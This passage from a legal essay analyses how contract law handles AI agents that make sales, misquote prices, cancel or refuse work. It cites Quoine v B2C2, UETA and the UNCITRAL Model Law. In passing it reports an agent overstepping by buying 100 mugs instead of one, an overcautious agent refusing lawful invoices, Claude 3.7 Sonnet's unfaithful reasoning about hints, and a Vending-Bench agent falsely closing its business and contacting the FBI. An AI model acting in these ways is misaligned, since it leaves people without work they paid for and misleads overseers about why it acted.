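Vagueness matters more when the counterparty can see it. If the retailer's page explains that the AI agent explores options and that staff confirm every order, a reasonable buyer would not take its messages as final. Otherwise, even a term the AI agent invented can become part of the agreement. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that an AI agent may overstep by filling in whatever its instructions leave out, and gives the example of one that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The seller of the mugs sees an ordinary bulk order. Likewise, if the retailer's AI agent adds free assembly to the desk sale, the buyer sees an ordinary sales incentive, and the objective test does not exclude a term because no human thought of it.

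Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, also start from AI's lack of intentions but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They would either ascribe intentions to AI programs or hold the people who use them to objective standards of conduct. They argue that the law sometimes considers what a person actually thought in order to protect human liberty, since a speaker who feared liability for every honest error might keep quiet. A program has no such liberty to protect, and nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human with software. Under this approach, a user whose AI agent makes a contract cannot object that they didn't know what it was doing.

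Ayres and Balkin give that last point a single sentence. Their worked examples are defamation and copyright, where they ask whether people designed and used a system with reasonable care. That test doesn't fit a claim for undelivered desks, where care is no defence. Scholz had anticipated part of this reasoning. She accepts that people who use algorithms take on a risk, but places that idea in tort, where it explains why they should compensate someone for harm but not why they promised anything. Ayres and Balkin's rule defeats the excuse of ignorance, but the buyer still needs a definite message that a court can treat as the retailer's offer or acceptance.

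European writers have looked for ways to put a human decision back into the process. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, examine how autonomous actions fit into EU contract law and propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its operational risk. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent. Under the traffic light system, a retailer might let its AI agent sell single desks unaided but require an employee to approve an order for 40.

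The list has precedents, since German law already requires people to marry and make their wills in person. It would suit serious, infrequent acts better than routine ones such as buying office furniture. The traffic light would cover more deals, but a buyer in a chat window can't see whether it was red. If the AI agent skipped the employee's approval, a court would still need a rule on whether the sale was valid.

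### Ticking the box

A customer rarely negotiates an online shop's terms. Either she ticks a box to accept them (clickwrap), or the shop claims that she accepted them by using the site (browsewrap). American courts generally hold her to terms she didn't know about only if the site gave her reasonably conspicuous notice of them and she then did something that clearly showed agreement. In *Berman v Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to send customers to arbitration because the notice was in tiny grey type near a much more prominent button. English law is broadly similar. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), an article by the law firm Cripps, explains that the seller must bring its terms sufficiently to the customer's attention before the sale, though she need not read them.

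Cripps concludes that a user has to accept whatever terms their AI system agrees to, because the system is an instrument. It argues that this is fair because merchants can't tell whether a customer is using AI, while customers choose what to use it for. But merchants increasingly can tell. A shop that takes orders through an API built for AI agents knows that no human is looking at its checkout page, so it can hardly rely on the size and colour of the type there to show that the customer saw the terms.

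Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, asks which act counts as acceptance and which terms it covers. A user may instruct an AI agent weeks before it finds a seller, and the terms may change in between. The acceptance might be the original instruction, the AI agent's click or the authorisation of the payment. Several sets of terms may also apply to one order, including those of the shop, the marketplace and the AI agent's supplier. Patel gives the example of a household AI agent that buys a substitute product whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription. The user authorised the purchase in a broad sense, but it is much harder to show that she agreed to pay every month.

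Patel thinks a customer who left the purchase to an AI agent has a better argument than usual that the contract is unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. Shops normally answer that the customer had a chance to read the terms, but this customer never saw the page. The shop can reply that she chose not to be there and could have told her agent to show her the terms first. That reply is fairly strong if she missed a routine returns policy, but weaker if she ended up with a subscription she never looked for. Even with an AI agent involved, she would usually also have to show that the terms themselves were unfair.

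The user's position is stronger if the AI agent never receives the notice. Software that reads a page's underlying text can pick up a grey footnote as easily as a headline, so a court might sensibly ask whether the terms were in the data the agent received. *The Next AI Frontier* (Davis Wright Tremaine, October 2025) reported that courts had yet to apply agency principles to autonomous AI systems, but an older case about software offers some guidance. In *Register.com v Verio* (2004), a company used an automated program to query a database of website owners every day, and the database's terms appeared only after each answer. A federal appeals court still held it to the terms because the company admitted knowing them and kept querying the database.

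Verio's staff knew the terms, so the case doesn't decide what happens if only the software receives them. But it suggests that a business whose AI agent orders from the same supplier every week will struggle to claim for long that it didn't know the terms. A consumer has a much stronger argument if their AI agent is making a first purchase through an interface that sent no terms.

### Two sets of terms

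In variant B, each side may have its own terms. Suppose the retailer's AI agent quotes a price on terms that cover delivery to the street door, and the owner's AI agent accepts "on our purchasing conditions", which require delivery into the office. Lawyers call this a battle of the forms. In the English case *Butler Machine Tool v Ex-Cell-O* (1977), a seller quoted £75,535 for a machine on terms that let it raise the price, and the buyer ordered on terms that did not allow an increase. The seller signed and returned a slip accepting the buyer's terms, and the court refused the seller's claim for another £2,892.

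English courts often favour whoever sent the last set of terms before the other side accepted or performed. Holder and McDonald expect this to become a battle of algorithms. Two AI agents, each instructed to insist on its own terms, could answer each other within a second until someone loaded the goods onto a lorry. Whose terms applied would then depend on when the goods were loaded. Under American law on sales of goods, courts often strike out both conflicting terms and substitute a standard rule. That seems better suited to software, because neither side gains by sending one more message.

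### What did the software mean?

Even agreed words can be unclear. Say the two AI agents settle on desks "ready for use by Monday", and the desks arrive on Friday unassembled, in 40 flat boxes. If humans had written the phrase, each side might have called its negotiator to testify about the negotiations. A court would also look at earlier deals between the parties and at customs in the furniture trade.

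In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman distinguishes a record of what an AI agent did from a record of why it did it, which people tend to conflate when they talk about an agent's log. A log can show the agent's instructions and permissions, the tools it used and what it committed to, and companies are well on the way to keeping such records reliably. But a trustworthy record of why the agent chose its words may not exist. Hoffman cites 2025 research by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, was given hints that changed its answers but acknowledged them in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Asking the model to explain itself months later is no more reliable, because it generates a new explanation each time.

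AI models are good at working out what humans meant. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document and a realistic dispute. Ordinary people were right about half the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time and the models 88 per cent. The models were almost perfect on commercially normal terms and right about 60 per cent of the time on unusual ones. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could treat such predictions as evidence that either side may contest, and that parties could use a "Choice of Model" clause to name the model that makes them.

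Arbel and Hoffman are careful about extending this method to contracts that AI agents write. The method works because humans who bargain leave traces of their trade-offs throughout the document. A model could predict the missing term in a machine-made contract just as accurately, but it would not recover any human's intention. Arbel and Hoffman tentatively suggest that the instructions then become the expression of what each party wanted, and the prompt becomes "the new parol evidence". Parol evidence is evidence from outside a written contract about what the parties agreed, which courts admit only for limited purposes. They say they have not solved the problem.

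The owner told her AI agent to get "40 desks my staff can sit at on Monday". Under the retailer's standing instructions, delivery never includes assembly. Neither party saw the other's prompt, so under the objective test neither prompt should control the meaning of the words they exchanged. Matching prompts would have been good evidence of a shared understanding, but parties whose prompts match are less likely to go to court.

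The old English case on such a clash is *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), about cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called Peerless. Two ships had that name, and the buyer said he had meant the other one. He did not have to take the cotton. Law teachers treat the case as an oddity, but Hoffman suspects that such misunderstandings could become ordinary for AI agents that have never dealt with each other and share no trade usage. The desks are an easier case than the cotton, since most people would say that a desk in a box isn't ready for use.

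Hoffman has also drafted a clause that would keep prompts, logs and reasoning traces out of disputes about what the contract means. Its exceptions include fraud and disputes about whether an AI agent had authority. Many companies would probably welcome the clause because it would spare them from handing over their instructions. But the prompts it excludes are often the only record of what a human on either side wanted.

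### A fingerprint for the terms

People have to find the terms before they can interpret them, and Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman argue that commerce between AI agents is weakest at this step. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they predict in a 2026 paper that courts will apply doctrines designed for humans, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results, and that the market will not build the missing legal infrastructure by itself. In one of their scenarios, which Hoffman describes, a company's AI agent makes 12,000 purchases over a weekend, and a configuration error lets it accept a clause that makes the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff unpack the goods and pay the invoices, which may ratify the clause even though nobody has seen it.

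The American Arbitration Association launched a partial remedy in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger and contributors including Google and IBM. The Legal Context Protocol is a free technical standard for recording which terms applied to a transaction. A seller puts a file at a fixed address on its website so that AI agents can find its terms. Before paying, the buyer's AI agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the system records the fingerprint with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the code to show which version applied.

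Other standards for AI shopping mostly deal with payment, identity and spending limits. Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem*, written before the launch, compares seven of them and credits only one with even partly recording acceptance of terms. The comparison comes from people promoting an alternative. The Association also has a commercial interest, because it sells arbitration and the protocol lets the parties choose in advance how to settle disputes. However, the parties can choose another provider, and the founders plan to hand the standard to a neutral foundation.

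The protocol would show which version of the terms was in force, which is what Patel asked. It could also prevent a battle of the forms if both AI agents had to confirm the same text before any money moved. The Association acknowledges that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable. It also can't show that a human had a fair chance to read the terms or that "ready for use" includes assembly. If the retailer's AI agent had quoted €90 for a €900 desk, the fingerprint would only be strong evidence of the quoted price.

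## When the AI agent gets the price or the terms wrong

Even if the retailer admits that the message quoting €90 was its own and that the owner accepted it, it can still argue that the price was a mistake. A seller who misstates a price normally has to honour it, because buyers need to be able to rely on an offer. But if the buyer knew that the seller did not mean the price, she cannot hold the seller to it. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake, because only one party has made an error.

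In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers of some hare skins had been negotiating a price per skin but mistakenly made their offer per pound. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of what the sellers intended. He lost because he could not reasonably have believed that they meant to offer that price. In 2003 a website in Singapore listed a printer worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six people ordered more than 1,600 of them. The courts released the seller because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

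The judges in these cases could ask what the buyers had been thinking. The objective test lets courts settle most questions about agreement without asking this, but to apply unilateral mistake they must decide what somebody knew. This makes unilateral mistake the hardest part of contract law to apply to AI agents. In variant B, no human had seen the price when the two AI agents agreed on it, so no human could have known it was wrong. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik have pointed out that if the rule required a human to have known, anyone who traded through software would be immune from it, however glaring the other side's error.

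### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading case on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place buy and sell orders, so that other users could always find someone to trade with. Quoine made about 98 per cent of the trades made for this purpose on its exchange.

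On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several systems and forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no warning because the program's error alerts were off. The existing orders dwindled until hardly any remained on the night of 19 April.

With so few orders to go by, the exchange's software calculated that two users who had borrowed ether from Quoine could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, paying in bitcoin. That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm whose software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the software a fallback price so it could keep running when there were too few orders. The fallback was ten bitcoin for one ether,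 when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether and received about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth only about 12 bitcoin. The exchange's software had not checked whether the buyers could pay, and it spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one buyer, Pulsar, which had about 13.5. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back.

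B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. Quoine had published a statement in March 2017 that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make this part of their contracts. It therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. The trial judge rejected that argument in 2019, and four of the five appeal judges agreed with him.

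### The programmer's knowledge

The majority described two forms of unilateral mistake in Singapore law. A contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party did not know but should have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably, for instance through sharp practice. (The judges observed that English authorities seem to doubt whether this milder form exists in England.)

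Quoine's argument failed at the first step because the majority found no mistake about a term. The exchange's software had placed orders for the two users at the best available price, and it bought at that price. The users mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a mistake about the circumstances of a deal does not undo a contract at common law, even if the other side knows of it.

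In case this was wrong, the majority also considered what B2C2 knew. Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange, where anyone would have noticed the price. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. Instead, the majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. His knowledge counts from the time he writes the program until the program makes the contract. A programmer who discovers a fault on the exchange therefore cannot innocently leave his software running to profit from it.

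On the evidence, Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He had cut it from 50 bitcoin to 10, and he did not know about the fault until after the trades. The trial judge found his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

The words "only ever" make the majority's test very hard to satisfy. Shops sometimes sell stock at a tenth of the list price, so someone who programmed software to buy everything at that discount could truthfully deny knowing that all the sellers would be mistaken, even if most were.

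### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, accepted that there was no mistake about a term, but thought the court should use its more flexible powers in equity to undo the trades. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, and he believed Boonen's email already showed this. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, reasoning that people who use them do not accept the risk of being bound by the results of an obvious breakdown.

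Lord Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness outweighed the case for reversing the trades. He pointed out that a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing. He would also have let a court refuse relief where an innocent third party had acquired rights. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody argued that this prevented a reversal.

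Lord Mance's test is closer to the way courts treat human buyers, who see the price and the market at the same time. The majority's test depends on what Boonen expected when he wrote the program, months before the orders ran out. One argument for the majority's test is that traders need to know whether a completed trade will stand, and on an exchange each trade can lead to others within seconds. That concern is much weaker for a sale of 40 desks that are still in a warehouse.

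### Prices that nobody wrote

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judges could therefore trace the price of ten bitcoin back to Boonen, who had chosen it. Since he was also a director of B2C2, they readily treated his knowledge as the company's.

A court could take neither step in the desk sale. No human chose the €90 price, and the people who trained the model work for the developer, which is not a party to the sale and does not know about it. But the Singapore Court of Appeal also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". A later court could use those words to examine what a deployer knew when it wrote the AI agent's instructions and left the agent running. The owner would then lose the €90 deal if she had told her AI agent to look for pricing errors, but not if she had told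 it only to find cheap desks.

Determinism may also be the wrong test. A developer can make a language model give almost the same answer every time, yet nobody can tell what price it will produce without running it. The majority's reasoning relied on a human having chosen the price. The trial judge expected the law to develop differently for AI that might "have a mind of its own", so he did not treat his approach as a rule for all software.

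A court might ask what the AI agent believed about the price. Matthew Oliver, whose views Gilbert + Tobin describes, thinks this inquiry would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive. He would instead treat anyone who deploys an AI agent as making an open offer to contract on whatever terms it proposes. This would make it simpler to decide whether the parties agreed, but taken literally it would exclude too many mistakes. A retailer that really offered to sell at any price its AI agent named could not say that €90 was a mistake. Oliver's approach therefore needs an implied exception for obvious errors, and a court would still have to decide to whom the error must be obvious.

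The owner could also use the majority's distinction between terms and circumstances against the retailer, arguing that the retailer was mistaken only about how well its AI agent worked, just as Quoine's users were mistaken about the exchange. The retailer can reply, fairly convincingly, that both sides in *Quoine* accepted that the trading programs had worked as intended, whereas its own AI agent had a list price of €900 and misstated it, which is more like the S$66 printer. The reply is less convincing in variant A, where the AI agent settled on €700 as a bulk discount and the retailer merely dislikes the result.

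### When a human mistypes the order

The American statutes on electronic contracts have a rule for errors, but it mainly protects humans who deal with machines. *Effect of change or error* is Arizona's version of the rule, which comes from section 10 of UETA. Suppose the owner means to order 40 desks but types 400, and the retailer's AI agent accepts without giving her a chance to correct the number. She can undo the order if she promptly tells the retailer about the error, follows its reasonable instructions for returning anything she has received, and has not benefited from the goods. The parties cannot contract out of this right.

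If the AI agent had shown her a summary and asked her to confirm it, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. UETA's drafters wanted to give businesses a reason to add this step. Article 14 of the United Nations Electronic Communications Convention gives a similar right in international trade, though it lets a person withdraw only the part of the message that contains the error.

These rules do not cover an error by an AI agent. If the owner's AI agent turns 40 into 400, no individual has made an error in the order. Section 10 also does not help her if she mistypes her instruction to that agent, because it covers errors made in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". The retailer cannot use these rules to escape the €90 price either. UETA's drafters classed a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error and generally left it to the law of mistake. In most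 of the United States, that law lets a party out of a seriously unfavourable deal if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party bore the risk of it. It does not usually require sharp practice by the other side.

Section 10 has another rule that could help companies whose AI agents trade regularly. If two companies agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that company can escape the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, the retailer and the small firm could agree that the buyer's system will compare every quote with the published catalogue. If the owner's AI agent skips the comparison and the retailer has done its own part, the retailer can avoid the €90 order without anyone having to decide what either AI agent knew.

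### Article 8 and its two conditions

Article 8 of the Model Law covers unexpected actions by automated systems. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the buyer cannot rely on an action by the retailer's system if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect it. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some participants feared that it would interfere with national contract law.

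The article covers programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference, as well as surprising results from systems that work as designed. It does not require a mistake about a term, so the retailer would avoid the first obstacle in *Quoine*. It also does not refer to the programmer. To decide what the retailer could have expected, a court looks at the circumstances of the particular action, such as the type of transaction, usual trade practice and any information the retailer had about how the system worked.

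Another advantage is that a court can use article 8 against a single term, such as the AI agent's promise that the retailer will buy the desks back in ten years at full price. A successful plea of mistake would normally undo the whole sale, but under article 8 the owner might keep the desks and lose only the promise. This would require that she knew, or had reason to know, that the retailer did not expect its AI agent to promise such a thing, which is easier to show than that the promise was a slip.

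The condition about the buyer's knowledge is ambiguous when she also uses an AI agent. According to UNCITRAL's guide, it is enough that "a reasonable person in the same situation" would have known. If we assume that this person has read the messages, the retailer can get out of the sale, which is close to Lord Mance's result. If we assume that she has left everything to software and is asleep, she knows nothing and the sale stands. The guide does not settle which reading is right, but the first seems better, because a condition about what a buyer should have known would achieve little if she could avoid it by not looking.

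### A laptop for €245

Under section 119(1) of the German Civil Code, a person can avoid a declaration that they did not want to make in that form, if they would not have made it knowing the facts. Justiz NRW (2010), the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, gives the example of a customer who wants a yellow alarm clock and accidentally points at a red one. The customer can avoid the order even if the shopkeeper did not notice the mistake. However, the customer must compensate the shopkeeper for what he lost by relying on the order, unless the shopkeeper knew or should have known of the mistake.

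The Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a software error on 26 January 2005. According to Ackermann (2013), an employee of an online shop had priced a laptop at €2,650 and entered the price in the shop's inventory system. Software then copied the price to the website's database, but an error in the transfer made the site show €245. The court let the shop avoid the sale, although the shop's order system had confirmed the purchase automatically. Ackermann describes the decision as a disguised attribution of a mistake, because the error occurred on the shop's side but not in the mind of whoever made the declaration. The decision is useful for cases involving AI agents because the court did not need to find a human who had been confused at the moment of sale.

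Lower courts have been practical about such errors. In a case about generators sold online far too cheaply, the trial court thought it made no difference whether someone had typed the price wrongly or the system had garbled it. The seller's message cancelling the order because of a "system error" was enough to avoid the contract. OLG Düsseldorf, the regional appeal court, dismissed the buyer's appeal.

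The seller must act without undue delay once it discovers the error. According to 2017 guidance from bevh, the German e-commerce association, a shop that has neither accepted the order nor sent the goods has no contract to avoid. A web shop often has some hours to notice a wrong price, but a retailer loses that time if its AI agent closes sales within the chat.

The retailer's difficulty is that German courts distinguish a slip in expressing a price from an error in working it out. Rüfner (2008), in *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a contractor who miscalculates a bid of €150,000 for public works and tries to withdraw it. According to the Federal Court, a calculation error is no ground for avoidance, even if the other side recognised it. (In extreme cases, a court can still refuse on grounds of good faith to let the other side insist on the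 contract.)

An AI agent's price could fall on either side of this line. If the agent "meant" €900 and lost a zero, the case resembles the laptop. If it generated reasoning about stock levels and arrived at €90, the case resembles the contractor's bid. The log may show such reasoning, but, as Hoffman warned, that is not reliable evidence of where the price came from. A sensible court would probably start from the price a human had set. The retailer entered €900 and never wanted to offer €90, however the agent arrived at that figure. If the retailer had let its agent choose any price, there would be no human price to compare with the message, and the retailer's case for avoidance would be weak.

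### Who gets the desks

When the owner herself sees the €90 quote, the retailer should be able to get out of the contract under nearly all of these rules. She knew the list price was €900, and nothing in the chat explained a 90 per cent discount. In Singapore, the retailer would need to prove that she actually knew of the error, but the court can infer this from what any sensible buyer would have thought. It also treats a buyer who deliberately ignores an obvious error as knowing about it. She therefore loses her claim for €32,400.

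At €700, she would probably win, because the price looks like an ordinary bulk discount. If the retailer refuses to deliver and other shops charge €900, her damages are 40 × €200 = €8,000. The retailer has little chance except under German law, where it would have to persuade a court that €700 was a slip and not the outcome of bargaining. Even then, it would owe her €2,000 if she had turned down the other shop's desks at €850 because she relied on the deal.

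The results now differ in variant B, where her AI agent read both the €900 price on the product page and the €90 price in the chat, but she saw neither.

| Rule | €90, owner sees the price | €700, owner sees the price | €90, only her AI agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | Retailer escapes if she realised the error | Sale stands | Sale probably stands, unless she set out to exploit errors |
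| Lord Mance | Retailer escapes | Sale stands | Retailer escapes |
| UETA section 10 | Left to the law of mistake | Left to the law of mistake | Left to the law of mistake, unless an agreed procedure applies |
| Convention article 14 | No help to the retailer | No help to the retailer | No help to the retailer |
| Article 8 of the Model Law | Retailer escapes | Sale stands | Retailer probably escapes |
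| German Civil Code | Retailer escapes if the price was a slip | Sale probably stands | Retailer escapes if the price was a slip |

The majority's approach gives an odd result in variant B. Because she did not see the price, the owner keeps a bargain that she would have lost if she had ordered the desks herself. A buyer could exploit this by making sure that no employee sees a price until the deal is complete. Lord Mance's test removes that advantage. A court could reach the same result with less guesswork by borrowing agency law's rule that an agent's knowledge counts as its principal's, and limiting it to information logged as received by her AI agent during the purchase.

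German law reduces the amount at stake from €32,400 to €2,000, which makes the dispute much easier to settle. The retailer can avoid the contract because of a slip whether or not the owner knew about it, so her knowledge affects only whether she gets the €2,000 for turning down the other desks.

### If everybody expects mistakes

Article 8 protects a retailer only from actions that it could not reasonably have expected, and Gilbert + Tobin objects that "the unexpected is to be expected of AI". If a retailer knows from bargaining experiments that its AI agent will sell below cost in about 31 of 10,000 negotiations, the owner can argue that the retailer expected the €90 sale, or at least sales like it. On that argument, deployers would bear more of the losses with every new study of AI errors.

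The wording of the article does not require courts to treat a retailer that knows its AI agent's error rate as having expected each error. The test is whether the retailer could have expected "the action", and UNCITRAL's guide directs courts to consider the particular action at the time it occurs. A retailer can expect a few bad sales a year without expecting a particular one. Courts have not refused to correct clerical errors just because employers have always known that clerks sometimes drop a zero. Counting a measured error rate against the retailer would also give it less reason to test its AI agent. Judging the retailer by what a reasonable business would have known limits that problem, because ignorance of published results would be no excuse.

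Still, the owner's argument has some force for errors that are both common and moderate. If the retailer's records show that customers regularly talk its AI agent into discounts of 30 per cent, it can hardly call the next one unexpected. It can also spread such losses by raising its prices. If each of those 31 sales cost it €2,000, the total would be €62,000, or €6.20 per negotiation. American mistake law leads to a similar result, because a party that knows it has only limited knowledge of a matter, and goes ahead anyway, may bear the risk of being wrong about it. A retailer that lets an AI agent set prices without checking them might fall under that rule, particularly if the agent has made the same kind of error before.

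Public knowledge of AI errors also affects buyers. A customer who saw desks at half price five years ago might have assumed there was a sale, but one who has since read about chatbots giving away stock has more reason to ask whether €450 is right. This makes it easier for the retailer to show that she should have known the price was wrong. However, the retailer's own knowledge of such errors makes it harder to show that it could not have expected the price. Article 8 requires both, so at €450 the retailer could prove the first and still have to sell the desks at that price. At €90 it has a good case on both conditions, unless its AI agent had made the same error the week before and the retailer had left it running.

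## When an AI agent cancels, refuses or stops

Businesses may use AI agents to perform their contracts. Suppose the owner of the small firm pays €1,200 in advance for a year of bookkeeping. The provider's AI agent sorts her invoices, checks them against the bank account and files her tax returns, but stops after seven months.

The provider is liable to her because it promised the bookkeeping and took the money. The developer that supplied the model would normally have promised her nothing. Agency law would change little here. A provider that had forbidden its AI agent to drop customers could argue that the cancellation was unauthorised, but it would still owe her five months of work.

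What she can claim depends more on how the AI agent withdrew. It might send her a notice cancelling the contract, refuse one task while carrying on with the rest, or stop without telling anybody. Alternatively, the developer may have trained the model to refuse certain work for every customer. ("Refuse" is shorthand, as "agree" was for the desks.)

### A notice of cancellation

Suppose the contract lets either side leave on a month's notice, and the AI agent emails that notice at the end of month seven. The notice probably takes effect. According to UNCITRAL, article 5 of the Model Law protects a system's offers and acceptances, and also its exercise of rights under a contract, including termination. The owner would get her bookkeeping for month eight and could then ask for the last four months' fees back, €400 in total. For more protection, she can insist on a clause requiring a manager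 to sign any notice.

A provider that regrets the notice might argue that it deployed the AI agent to keep books, not to end contracts. This argument has some basis, because Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". But it is weaker if the AI agent handles all the provider's correspondence, because the cancellation would then look to the owner like any other message from the provider.

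If the contract runs for a fixed year and neither side may leave early, the same email may be a repudiation. In English law, a repudiation does not end the contract by itself. The owner can treat the contract as over and claim damages immediately, or she can hold the provider to it. In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), a traveller hired a courier to start on 1 June, then wrote to him on 11 May to cancel. The courier sued on 22 May and won.

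A court would ask whether a reasonable person in the customer's position would conclude that the provider was not going to perform. In *Woodar v Wimpey* (1980), a company wrongly relied on a cancellation clause in a contract to buy land. The House of Lords held by three to two that this was not a repudiation, because the company had not shown that it would refuse to perform if a court rejected its reading of the clause. Likewise, an AI agent that cancels under the wrong clause might not repudiate the contract on the provider's behalf if the provider's staff are willing to be corrected. A cancellation that arrives an hour after a renewal offer looks like a malfunction, and a reasonable customer would check before relying on it.

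To check, she may need to reach a human. California will make this easier at large companies when AB 1609 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or schedule a callback, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation. A small bookkeeping company would not have to comply.

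If an employee finds the email the next morning and tells the owner to ignore it, the provider has retracted its repudiation. English law allows this until she has told the provider, or otherwise made clear, that she is treating the contract as over. American law also rules out retraction once she has materially changed her position, for instance by hiring another bookkeeper. A valid notice is harder to take back, because once it has reached the owner, the provider usually needs her consent. So a provider whose AI agent cancels by mistake is oddly in a better position if it had no right to cancel. German law may soften this result, because the provider could try to avoid the notice as a slip, as the online shop did with its €245 laptop, though it might have to compensate the owner.

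### Refusing one task

If the owner asks the AI agent to leave cash sales out of her tax return and it refuses, nobody has broken the contract. The provider did not promise to help her evade tax, and a court would not enforce such a promise.

A refusal is more awkward when the task is lawful. Suppose a firm's AI agent will not record payments to a supplier of kitchen knives because the model classifies them as weapons deals. The provider promised to record all the firm's invoices, so it is in breach, even if the model's caution is sensible in general. The firm's owner can claim the cost of having someone else record the payments, which might be €20.

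She usually cannot end the whole contract over €20. English courts often ask whether a breach deprives the customer of substantially the whole benefit of the contract, and American courts ask whether it is material. Refusing to record three invoices would not meet those tests, but refusing to file the annual tax return might well, and repeated refusals could. A provider that answers her complaints by saying that the AI decides what it will process has more or less said that it will not keep its promise.

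A provider can prevent such disputes by listing the work it does not do. A clause that let the AI agent refuse any task for any reason would be riskier because, read literally, it would leave the provider with no obligation. Scholz's worry about illusory promises fits this clause much better than the sale of the desks.

### Stopping without notice

AI agents sometimes give up for unexpected reasons. In one run of the first version of Vending-Bench, published in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its vending machine business had failed and declared it closed. When the simulation kept charging a daily fee of $2, the model tried to report this to the FBI. Anyone reading the log would have known something was wrong, but if an AI bookkeeping agent stopped in the same way, the customer would see only that no reports arrived.

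When an AI agent stops without explanation, it may be unclear whether the provider still intends to perform the contract. A day without service is probably an outage, and at most a small breach. Several weeks without service, including a missed tax deadline, suggest that the provider will not perform. In American sales law, a buyer with reasonable grounds for doubt can demand assurance that the seller will perform, and can treat the contract as repudiated if none comes within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days. Many American courts accept a similar rule for services. In Germany, the customer would normally set a deadline and could end the contract if the provider missed it.

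She would be wise to send such a demand to a human, because another AI agent may reply that everything is on schedule. If she waits because of that reply, the provider can hardly blame her for waiting.

### Force majeure and a provider's own software

Businesses often ask to be excused for events beyond their control, such as floods and wars. Lawyers call this force majeure. UNCITRAL leaves force majeure to national law, and mentions it among the rules that may deal with unexpected results from automated systems. The French Civil Code requires an event that the party could not control, could not reasonably have foreseen when it made the contract, and could not avoid by appropriate measures. English law has no such general rule, so a party needs a clause in the contract or has to show that events have made performance impossible or radically different from what it promised.

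A failure of the provider's own AI agent would rarely qualify under any of these rules. The provider chose the software, decided what it could do without supervision, and could have kept a human bookkeeper available. Article 10 of the Model Law also prevents the provider from using the mere fact that a machine was doing the work as an excuse.

The provider has a better argument for being excused if the developer's servers fail or the developer withdraws the model. The United Nations sales convention of 1980 covers goods and not bookkeeping, but it has a useful rule here. A seller who engages someone else to perform is excused only if the obstacle was beyond the control of both of them. Under that rule, an ordinary software fault at the developer would not excuse the provider. Outages are also common enough for any provider to foresee. Even a government ban on the model would not make bookkeeping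 impossible, because other models and human bookkeepers could do it at a higher price.

In Germany, a provider owes damages only if it was at fault, but the law presumes fault unless the provider disproves it. A provider might try to disprove it by showing that it tested its AI agent carefully. German law also makes a business answer for the faults of people it uses to perform its contracts, and scholars disagree about whether that rule extends to software. If it does not, a customer could be denied damages for an AI agent's error even though the provider would have had to pay if an employee had made the same error. That difference seems a poor reason to deny her damages, and courts could avoid this result by treating the provider's decision to rely on unsupervised software as the fault.

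### A claim for €1,300

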